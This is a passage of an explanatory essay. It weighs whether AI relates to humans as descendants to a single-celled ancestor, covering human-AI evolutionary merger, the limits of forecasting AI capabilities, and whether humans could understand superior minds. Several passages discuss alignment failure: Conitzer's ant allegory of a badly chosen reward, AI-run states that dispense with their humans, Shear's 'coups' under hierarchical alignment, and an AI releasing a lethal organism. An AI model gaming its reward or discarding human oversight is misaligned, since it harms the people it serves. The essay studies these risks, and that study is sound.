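**Replicating AI.** AI systems copy themselves, vary and evolve as a separate lineage, and humans then form a partnership with them. Each side would have to do better with the other than without it, and the two would have to become reliably coupled. This resembles the merger of microbes that produced the complex cell. It would also bring the problems of biological partnerships, in which interests diverge and each side needs a way to punish or avoid a partner that exploits it. Ofria's experience with Avida suggests that people could find it hard to punish or avoid such a partner.

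**Inherited AI.** Parents could pass an AI system on to their children, including what it had learned from them. A reliable rule for passing it on would be enough, without putting anything into an egg or sperm. In Rainey's 2023 version, the law requires everyone to have an AI device and to copy its contents to a device for each child. He points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions. Families whose combination of people and AI worked well might leave more descendants with similar combinations. Over generations, people could become so dependent on their devices that the law was no longer needed. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

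A human generation lasts 25 years or more, while AI products change within months, so a child who inherited a parent's AI would probably soon replace it with a newer model that millions of other families also used. But according to Rainey's essay, the device and its operating system can change as long as the learned state of the algorithms is passed on. Even so, the inherited part might be only a small personal part of a product that everyone shares. For selection to act on combinations of humans and AI, the differences between families' AIs would have to last and to affect how many children those families had.

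Firms look like better candidates. They compete and differ, but they do not ordinarily leave offspring. Rainey suggests that this could change if an AI system held a firm's routines, training methods and ways of making decisions, because someone could copy the system to a new site and recruit new people around it. The new firm would resemble the old one much as offspring resemble a parent. Copying a firm does not require waiting for anyone to be born, so selection among firms could happen far faster than selection among families.

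In 2023 Rainey called transitions involving humans and AI "imminently realizable". He is more careful in his later paper, which sets out the conditions by which people could recognise such a transition. Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) stresses that the paper does not predict one. The transition might be hard to notice because AI first appears as an ordinary tool.

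### A joint individual without a joint mind

Between those two papers, Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg published an opinion piece on the subject. Bownds (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, reprints its opening, which imagines an AI spread across society, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". As people and this AI came to depend on each other, selection might begin to act on the two together. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) suggests that humans could provide reproduction and energy while AI served as the centre for information. The institute lists some early signs, including AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education.

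In their 2025 article, Rainey and Hochberg compare this with the origin of the complex cell, but acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because that cell arose from two lineages that already reproduced independently. The criteria in Rainey's 2026 paper raise a further difficulty, because they leave a nonreplicating, or persistent, AI largely outside full evolutionary individuality unless the combination of human and AI reproduces. The 2025 article therefore makes a better case for deep dependence than for a new organism.

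Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, accepts the evolutionary framework and argues that whether such an individual would think is a separate question. Many biological collectives evolve as units without having a collective mind. For a person and an AI to form a single cognitive individual, Shi requires them to maintain shared representations of events over time, which both can use and revise. These representations must guide many activities, such as planning and conversation, and remain subject to the person's own goals and judgement. Heavy reliance is not enough. A driver may be lost without a navigation system, but the system is still an external aid. Shi distinguishes five levels of integration.

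| Level | What it involves | Shi's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could stop using the AI without changing their habits of thought | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | The AI finds or organises information, and the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common today |
| Recurrent functional coupling | Person and AI settle into lasting routines in which each responds to the other | Emerging |
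| Partial informational integration | Shared records make what happens next depend on their joint history | Possible with AI agents and workflows |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI jointly maintain and revise representations that serve many areas of thought | Not established |

Shi's distinction suggests that humans could join with AI without sharing its understanding. A liver cell in a person who can do algebra cannot do algebra itself. Similarly, a joint individual could achieve remarkable things while its human members understood no more than they do now.

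### AI as a new kind of cell

Shear offers a friendlier picture, in which AI and humans are parts of the same tissue. Faggella (2025), in *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, introduces an interview about this vision of AGI as a kind of living system. Humans are neighbouring cells in this picture, whereas in the ancestor comparison they are the primitive cell that evolution left behind.

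Shear's company, Softmax, studies what it calls organic alignment. Its *Align to flourish* explains that liver and muscle cells do different work from day to day but share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing. The usual method of alignment, which the company calls hierarchical, makes an AI follow rules or a person's wishes. Softmax argues that this method fails when the rules or the person in charge is wrong, and becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more capable.

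McKenzie raises the obvious objection, cancer, early in his interview. Shear answers that most cells stay healthy without the immune system stopping them, that cells exposed to a cancer-causing substance will kill themselves before they turn cancerous, and that the immune system deals with the exceptions. In an exchange in the forum post *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, he says that failures of organic alignment look like cancer and failures of hierarchical alignment look like coups. His critic replies that an immune system gives a false sense of security if attackers have a large enough advantage over defenders. The critic also doubts that engineers should copy evolution here, because evolution could not have tried top-down design even if it worked better.

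A more basic problem is that AI and humans share no genes, whereas a body's cells cooperate largely because they are clones. Copies of a single AI model are about as alike as the cells of one body, so if kinship had the same effect in AI at all, it would favour cooperation among the copies, not between AI and people. This is a critical difference unless something other than kinship can lead AI and humans to cooperate.

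Shear proposes care as a substitute, which an AI would develop by growing up in a particular community and continuing to learn from it. He tells McKenzie that a cell is the wrong thing to aim for, because it is aligned without knowing it and cannot adapt when something goes wrong. He wants an AI that understands itself as part of humanity and intends to stay that way. Perhaps someone can build one, but the evidence would have to come from work on AI, since the biology of cells no longer supports the conclusion. Softmax is at an early stage of that work, and its first goal is to get small groups of simulated agents to align with one another in simple, game-like worlds.

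### What the parts of a body give up

Humans might become parts of something larger instead of dying out. The cells that made this change lost the ability to reproduce independently, and many of them die early because the body is better off without them. A damaged cell that destroys itself helps the body, but few people would want to be in that position in a society run by AI.

The complex cell formed when two microbes merged. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion and lost most of its genes. Rainey warns in his 2026 paper that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, because selection generally doesn't depend on which part came first or which made the other. In his essay, he expects that both partners would lose the ability to reproduce on their own, and that people born into the union would be barely aware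 of their ancestors' independence.

Hochberg, however, calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening" in the Max Planck Institute's release. He notes that many earlier transitions reduced autonomy and led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But a more stable whole is not necessarily better for its parts, since people, unlike mitochondria, can be miserable in a very stable society. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) reports that Rainey and Hochberg want people to steer towards cooperative integration while keeping human agency. Biology offers no precedent for achieving both, if Rainey is right that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition.

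Competition could make the combination harder still. An opinion piece in Scientific American describes two hypothetical AI-run states where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One spends lavishly on what its people want. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and might eventually take over the first state and dispense with its own humans too. Rainey expects a milder version of this in companies built around AI, which would tend to select and keep people who comply with the system's routines.

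People already belong to families, firms and armies without becoming like cells. One reason, according to Shear, is that they can join a group, belong to several at once, and leave. A liver cell cannot leave its body for another. How much autonomy people would keep in partnership with AI therefore depends on whether they could still leave it, and could earn a living and raise children without it. The Max Planck Institute warns in a release that this may become harder as people rely on AI for memory, decisions and coordination. That could happen long before anyone had reason to speak of a new organism.

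## How far humans can predict what a more capable AI could do

Unlike the single-celled ancestor, people make forecasts about AI and can check whether they were right. The comparison can therefore hold for foresight only if even the best-informed observer could not have predicted the path evolution took, and the development of AI is unpredictable in the same way.

### Replaying the tape of life

Two palaeontologists disagreed about whether such an observer could have predicted humans. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life like a tape and letting it run again. If every replay resembled the original, he reasoned, what happened more or less had to happen (quoted in *A network analysis of early arthropod evolution and the potential of the primitive*). He expected the replays to differ. Even after a million of them, he wrote, "I doubt that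 anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again" (quoted in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*).

*Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* gives 600 million years ago as an example of where Gould's tape might restart, close to the time of the single-celled ancestor. Gould thought that luck had largely decided which early animal body plans survived. He suggested that there might have been no vertebrates if *Pikaia*, a small swimming Cambrian animal and early relative of the vertebrates, had died out.

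Simon Conway Morris drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. He compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean, according to *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*. In his view, Earth has a limited number of niches, and each poses problems with a limited number of workable solutions. His main evidence is convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions. For example, bacteria and archaea independently evolved rotating motors that drive the tails they swim with, according to his *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable*.

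Convergent evolution suggests that a good enough biologist could have predicted some of what evolved, such as swimming and sight. The ability that matters most here is an intelligence that builds machines. As far as anyone knows, this has evolved only once on Earth, so convergence can't show that it was likely.

A long experiment with bacteria shows that an outcome can be easy to imagine but hard to predict. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain and grew them in identical conditions. Their liquid contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. After 15 years, or about 31,500 generations, cells in one population evolved the ability to use it, and their descendants took over that population. After 30 years, none of the other eleven had done so, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues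 (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

Lenski's group had frozen samples along the way, so they could restart evolution from earlier points. In 2008 Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski reported that none of 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain became citrate users. Cells from later in the successful population's history did so significantly more often, so an earlier mutation had probably made the change more likely. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out that biologists use "contingency" both for an event that is unlikely and for one that depends on an earlier event. The citrate result seems to involve the second kind, which arises when a mutation helps only in cells that already carry certain others. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that the order of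 events would not matter in this way if every mutation had the same effect whatever came before it.

An observer who knew what was in the flasks in 1988 could have predicted that any cell able to eat citrate would prosper, but not which population would evolve that ability or when. Evolution was therefore only partly predictable, even over a few decades and under controlled conditions. The same may be true of AI, and people's predictions about AI are on record.

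### What a scaling law predicts

Developers can forecast one property of a language model quite precisely. A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Its loss measures how badly it does this: the more probability it gives to the token that actually comes next, the lower the loss. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published this version in 2022:

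*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the predicted loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, because no one could predict text perfectly. Researchers find the constants by fitting the formula to the losses of models they have already trained. The DeepMind team's values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

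For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, the size term is 0.083 and the data term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. Making both the model and the text ten times larger takes about 100 times as much computing and reduces the terms to 0.038 and 0.086, which lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token rises from about 14% to about 16%. Other researchers have since refitted the same data and obtained different constants, so the example illustrates the method and is not a forecast for any current model.

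Nobody can tell from those two percentage points whether the larger model will be able to prove theorems. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and the passages that require a particular ability may be a tiny part of that text. Many tasks also require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a proof has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 1% of such proofs. At 95% per step it will finish 36%, and at 99% it will finish 82%. Someone who looks only at finished proofs will see an ability appear quite suddenly, although the model improved steadily.

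Researchers call an ability emergent if they could not have predicted it from smaller models. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) discusses the difficulty of making such predictions. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in the loss in only 39% of cases, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports accurate predictions for the average score across many tasks but much noisier ones for individual tasks.

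Better methods reduce the problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) confirms that some abilities improve with scale while others level off or get worse. It uses a small neural network to predict a model's scores from its progress so far. The network's average error across 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. But a method like this can only predict scores on tests that already exist. The DeepMind formula covers only the first stage of training, whereas developers now add a great deal of further training and let models reason at length and use tools.

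### Forecasts and results

Forecasters have also tried to predict AI progress directly. In 2022, a tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares 38 of the forecasts with the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median answers of 421 people surveyed around the end of 2024 about the coming year. Most respondents were recruited through a newsletter and social media, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

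Two more recent sources cover 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of experts and superforecasters. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* is a prediction market where traders bet play money on the best score on a set of very hard mathematics problems.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
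|---|---|---|---|
| Would AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2022 | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes, in July 2025 |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 | 2022 | Superforecasters $4.50 per kg, experts $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Best score on FrontierMath (mathematics) by the end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-Bench Verified (programming) by the end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 88% | 80.9% |
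| Best score on Cybench (cybersecurity) by the end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | 62% | 82% |
| Would OpenAI raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025? | Around the end of 2024 | 30% chance | Yes |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 | Around the end of 2024 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Longest software task, in hours of expert work, that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | Experts 3.4, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 by 8 May 2026 |
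| Would the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 reach 90% by the end of 2026? | By early May 2026 | 4% chance | 97.6% in September 2026 |

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Across four tests of mathematics and language, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and far more machinery to be removing carbon dioxide from the air than there was.

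The forecasts for 2025 were much better, at least for test scores. Some forecasters had an advantage in mathematics, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% while the survey was open. The forecasters did worse on questions about what AI would do in the world. For example, many doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help with biological weapons, and Epoch AI says this is the main reason they underestimated the risk rating.

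Predictions can also overestimate AI progress. *AI 2027* laid out a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, and a later check by the same team, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), found that events were moving at about 70–90% of the predicted speed.

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about things that change slowly. Still, the result suggests that much of human foresight about AI comes from extending past trends. No cell had this skill, but it works only for quantities that someone has been measuring, and only while the trend continues.

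In January 2026, the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted on the blog Planned Obsolescence the longest software task that AI would complete about half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long it takes a human expert. The record was just under five hours, and her median forecast was 24. In February a new model reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66. Weeks after her prediction, in the blog's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called it much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure it. METR, which runs the test, had almost run out of tasks that were hard enough.

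### The case of FrontierMath Tier 4

The forecasts for FrontierMath Tier 4 were far off. Epoch AI, a research organisation, added the tier in July 2025 as the hardest part of its mathematics test. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems, each based on a research project of several weeks. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reports in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！* (2026) that the best score at launch was about 5% and that Epoch warned AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

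The record then rose to 19% and 31%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model before it*, and to 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote that problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

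Part of the jump from 38% to 83% came from corrections to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that a revision published in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7. If all 19 had wrong answers on file, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored at most 62% on the original 50. The traders who thought 90% unlikely may therefore have been less wrong about AI than they appear. But the last three scores, all from the revised test, still rose by almost 15 points in about three months.

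A model's high score on Tier 4 was a poor guide to its performance on unsolved problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. The models had to prove or disprove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four resolved none.

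Yet on 1 August, OpenAI had announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten major open problems, using computing that would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices. The two results are compatible because OpenAI chose which problems to announce. One of its researchers said it had tried other major problems without success.

The announcement came close to refuting another of Cotra's predictions for 2026. She had listed five tasks that AI would probably still be unable to do by the end of the year, and she expected to be right about four of them. One of the five was writing a paper from scratch for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. OpenAI's researchers prepared the manuscripts together with the model, so it did not quite write them from scratch.

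One of Astra's ten results was the existence of non-sofic groups, a central open question in group theory, a branch of algebra. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* recounts that once people knew Astra had settled the question, they found that Sol and Fable, which were already in public use, could also settle it in an ordinary chat window. People had missed something that existing systems could do, so even a perfect forecast of next year's models would not have given them a full list of abilities.

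Competing AI companies have built systems with similar abilities within months of one another. This looks more like the convergent evolution Conway Morris describes than like Lenski's experiment, in which a new ability evolved in only one of twelve bacterial populations. But it is only weak evidence that AI's path is fixed, because the results are not independent. The companies hire from the same pool of researchers, read the same papers and train on much of the same text.

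### Predicting the winner without the moves

People can also predict the outcome a more capable mind will reach. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a brilliant chess player if you cannot predict his moves. A weak player can only guess whichever move looks best, and would make the same guess for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster. The belief still means something, because it leads the weak player to expect Kasparov to win. Yudkowsky finds it remarkable that he can predict the outcome of a process without predicting any of the steps.

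Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player has a rating *d* points above another's, the standard formula for the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

with a draw counting as half a win. For a lead of 200 points this gives 0.76. The formula needs only past results, so someone who barely knows the rules can use it.

A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that nobody can predict a single coin toss, yet about half of many tosses will be heads, and a coin is not intelligent. The reader is right that unpredictable steps with a predictable result do not prove intelligence. But the proportion of heads is predictable because the tosses are numerous and independent, so ten tails in a row do not make heads more likely on the next toss. Kasparov's result is predictable because he responds to whatever stands in his way. If his opponent blocks one plan,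 he will look for another.

People can sometimes predict what a more capable AI will achieve without knowing how it will do it, which is more than the single-celled ancestor could do for its descendants. If a system is much better than people at finding flaws in software, and someone sets it to break into a network, it will probably get in. The defenders can expect this without knowing which flaw it will use. But they can't repair a flaw they haven't identified, so expecting the break-in doesn't always help them prevent it.

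Predicting the outcome also requires knowing what the stronger player is trying to achieve. The rules of chess define the goal, and the moves affect nothing off the board. Outside chess, an observer may not know the goal, and how a system achieves it can matter more than the result. Someone who asks a very capable system to cut a hospital's costs can reasonably expect lower costs, but will care a great deal about how it cuts them.

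Yudkowsky's argument concerns contests that people already know about. An observer of early apes might have guessed that cleverer ones would get more food, but would not necessarily have thought of antibiotics or money. The novelist Vernor Vinge went further and claimed that what follows superhuman intelligence is unknowable, which is more than the chess example supports.

### The next few generations and the distant future

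Unlike the single-celled ancestor, humans can predict much of what the next few generations of AI will be able to do. They can forecast a model's loss, its average performance and often its score on a particular test, and they can expect it to improve at most of the things developers are working on. But they often misjudge, sometimes by a lot, when a given ability will arrive and what it will allow people to do. Traders thought a score of 90% on Tier 4 was very unlikely within eight months, but OpenAI exceeded it within about four. A government or company that plans around a central forecast therefore needs to prepare for abilities that arrive a year or more early.

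The evidence is much thinner for the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so we can't use a good record over three years to decide whom to believe about the next fifty. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the experts gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039 and a 75% chance that it happens by 2065. Those dates are 26 years apart, even though AGI is defined by comparison with today's professionals. Nobody has a record of predicting what a system far beyond that level could do.

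Trends may also stop being useful, because those in these forecasts all come from a period when people did much of the work of improving AI, and progress could change speed if AI systems take over building their successors. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* makes the related point that an evolving population that reliably improves over a short time will not necessarily reach the best possible result over a longer one. Even if people can predict each model from the one before it, errors accumulate, so they may not be able to predict the hundredth from the first.

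The ancestor comparison is more plausible about distant AI than about the next few models, but even about distant AI, humans know some things that a cell did not. If current physics is right, no AI will send a message faster than light. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop, so no AI will write one that does. These limits rule out some abilities, but they leave room for far more than humans can do now, and humans can't use them to predict which abilities will come first.

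## Whether humans could understand what a more capable AI does

People can fail to predict something and still understand it once someone explains it. A club chess player rarely guesses a grandmaster's next move but can usually see the point of it with good commentary. Babylonian astronomers, on the other hand, predicted eclipses without knowing what caused them. People's mixed record in forecasting AI therefore does not show whether they could understand what a more capable AI does.

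The ancestor comparison is weaker on understanding than on prediction, because humans can follow explanations and a single-celled organism cannot. The comparison would hold only if a more capable AI did things that humans could not understand even with a patient teacher.

### Vinge's opaque wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) compared the creation of superhuman intelligence with the rise of human life on Earth. He called the event a singularity because people would have to discard their existing models of the world, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

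Vinge distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which are like human minds but run faster, from "strongly superhuman" minds, which differ in more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined running a dog's mind very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts would add up to any human insight. Strongly superhuman minds might exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He thought human ideas of good and evil would not fit such a world because they assume separate, stable minds that communicate slowly.

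The dog example shows that speed cannot make up for a missing ability, but it doesn't show that humans lack an ability they would need to understand a more capable AI. Vinge's description of merging minds is also fairly easy to follow, even if nobody can say what merging would feel like.

Five years later, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, and 13 did. Several of them objected to the claim that the future would be unknowable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means that people cannot know what follows superintelligence, not only that they do not know it now. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to make the outcome good, because nobody could tell what any present action would lead to.

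Bostrom thought people could already predict some of what a superintelligence would do. It would probably spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and if several superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of their behaviour. Most importantly, its makers would be able to influence its values. Someone who knew those values could expect the world to move towards whatever satisfied them best, even if the goal was as odd as making as many park benches as possible. He conceded that superhuman minds might be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish in one respect, since people might not be able to work out what arrangement of matter would contain the most pleasure, or imagine what living in such a world would be like.

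Bostrom's case depends heavily on the makers' influence over the AI's values, which the ancestor comparison rules out, and it concerns prediction more than understanding. Hanson's own comment addressed understanding directly. He rejected the idea that minds form a single ladder on which each is baffled by those well above it. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they cannot think abstractly at all, and that a mind that can think abstractly and knows a good deal about minds in general can understand much about minds more capable than itself. He added that groups of people already understand things that no member does. For example, about a hundred mathematicians produced the original proof, thousands of pages long, that classifies the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry.

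Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this, though his intuition still favoured the stronger claim. In a shorter restatement, *Singularity* (1998), he said only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also imagined a being whose conscious part was not much deeper than a person's but drew on an enormous amount of unconscious work. People might be able to follow such a being's decisions but not everything that went into them.

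### Humans in the service of ants

It is hard for a person to illustrate an idea that no human could have. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer avoids this difficulty by putting humans in the place of the more capable AI and ants in the place of humans. He supposes that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and asks what would count as success by the ants' own concepts. He explores a different kind of alignment in each of seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants, and assumes that each kind is technically possible so that he can ask whether it would be worth having.

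1. Fixed tasks. Humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, and take no interest in anything else. When ants begin dying in large numbers, nobody has a theory of infectious disease, and colonies collapse.
2. A badly chosen reward. Humans get deep satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore cover much of the land with anteater farms and release the animals beside the ants in order to spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats many ants first.
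3. Free study but fixed tasks. Humans learn enough in their spare time to identify the fungus that is killing the ants. They still do only their old jobs, and as colonies die they have more time to study.
4. Advice only. Humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they may not intervene, and they cannot explain disease to an ant.
5. Recognisable actions only. Humans may steer an infected ant away from its colony, because ants can recognise that kind of action. An antifungal drug is too far beyond the ants' understanding, so humans may not make one.
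6. Protected concepts. Humans may do anything except alter the ant hill or certain other parts of the ants' surroundings. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to keeping the ants safe. The ants stay on Earth, because a hill in space would have to be a different kind of hill.
7. Guessing what the ants would want. A council tries to work out what ants would choose if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. The council's members disagreed about this, and nobody can ask the ants.

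In stories about badly chosen rewards, people usually see their mistake by the end. Conitzer's ants could not see theirs even afterwards, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. The council's question may have no answer, because an ant that could understand relativity would hardly be an ant any more. If the council tried to give the ants as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, it would be following its own view of what is good for them.

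Some of these failures would be much milder for people. The advice-only arrangement fails for ants because they can't learn what a disease is, but people can. People can also accept help they don't understand. They used inoculation against smallpox long before anyone knew about viruses, because they could see that inoculated people were more likely to survive, a comparison an ant cannot make. But this works only when people can recognise a good result, and Conitzer is most worried about options that human concepts do not fit.

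Conitzer also doubts that many alignment researchers have in mind an AI that is to humans as humans are to ants, and he gives five ways in which a real AI might differ. One is that it might be only somewhat cleverer than people, who could then still follow it with enough effort and help. He finds it implausible that humans are already close to a peak of intelligence, since they appeared so recently. He thinks it more plausible that language and culture can keep extending what people understand, but he doubts anyone can be confident that people will eventually be able to understand everything important. His example is quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century.

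An AI might instead be far superior in only a few abilities, which Conitzer considers more realistic. It might, for example, quickly create and release an organism that kills everyone, while understanding the world less well than people do. Or it might imitate people without much understanding but be dangerous because of its speed and scale. AI systems found new proofs in 2026, which makes it harder to believe that the strongest current systems have so little understanding, at least in mathematics. An AI might also lack superhuman intelligence but be able to build a system that has it. Finally, an AI might surpass people at everything except knowing what it is like to be human, much as a scientist who had spent her life in a black-and-white room might know all about colour vision but not what red looks like. People would then have something to teach the AI, though it is unclear how they could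 teach it.

Any of these systems could be unsafe, but they weaken the case for comparing humans to ants. Whether that comparison could ever be accurate depends on whether human understanding has a limit.

### Deutsch, McGinn and the limits of minds

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any other being can. He starts from a result in the theory of computation that a single general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that brains are physical objects that compute, and that human brains are universal in this sense. If understanding an explanation is a kind of computation, then humans can understand any explanation that another being can. A superintelligence would have more speed and memory, but people could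 add to their own with better tools. Deutsch compares belief in things that humans could never understand to belief in the supernatural.

Damien Sullivan had made a similar suggestion in the discussion that Hanson collected. He thought the gap between a human and a superior mind might be like the gap between an old computer and a newer one with more memory, rather than the difference in kind between a computer and a wristwatch. He conceded that some ideas might have too many parts for a human mind to hold, and that he might never find out if he was wrong.

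The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. Rats cannot grasp some ideas that monkeys can, and monkeys cannot grasp some that humans can, so he saw no reason to think that humans can grasp every idea. He believed that consciousness has a natural explanation in the brain but that humans cannot form the concepts it requires. The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly separates problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, from mysteries, which are beyond them.

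Deutsch's argument has a gap, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it. Someone with enough paper and time could do all the arithmetic inside a language model by hand and have no idea what the resulting text was about. The philosopher John Searle made a related point in 1980 with the example of someone who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Deutsch's argument also requires that people can always create an explanation that makes sense of the steps, which the theory of computation does not prove.

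McGinn's argument has a different weakness. He extends a pattern from rats and monkeys to humans, but rats and monkeys have no language in which to state and discuss theories. It is also hard to tell a question that humans cannot answer from one they have not answered yet. The Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years, and it would have been a mistake to infer during that time that humans could never prove it.

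Language, writing and proof have greatly extended what people can understand without any change in their brains. As Roden points out, nobody has an inborn sense of very large numbers. People can calculate with them because they have learned numerals and procedures such as long division, which break a calculation too hard to do all at once into easy steps. Language also lets people examine a thought and criticise it. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whom Roden discusses, even argued that people cannot have beliefs without understanding that they could be mistaken, and that they acquire this understanding by talking with one another.

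A mathematical proof similarly breaks an argument into steps small enough to check. No cell or ant has anything comparable. But a person may follow every step of a proof and still not see why its conclusion is true, and some proofs have too many steps for anyone to read.

### A proof of 17 million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a good test, because people know that it is correct but have not yet absorbed it. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros are connected to the prime numbers. There are 78,498 primes below one million, and a formula by Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). If Riemann was right, the errors in such estimates stay within narrow limits however far anyone counts.

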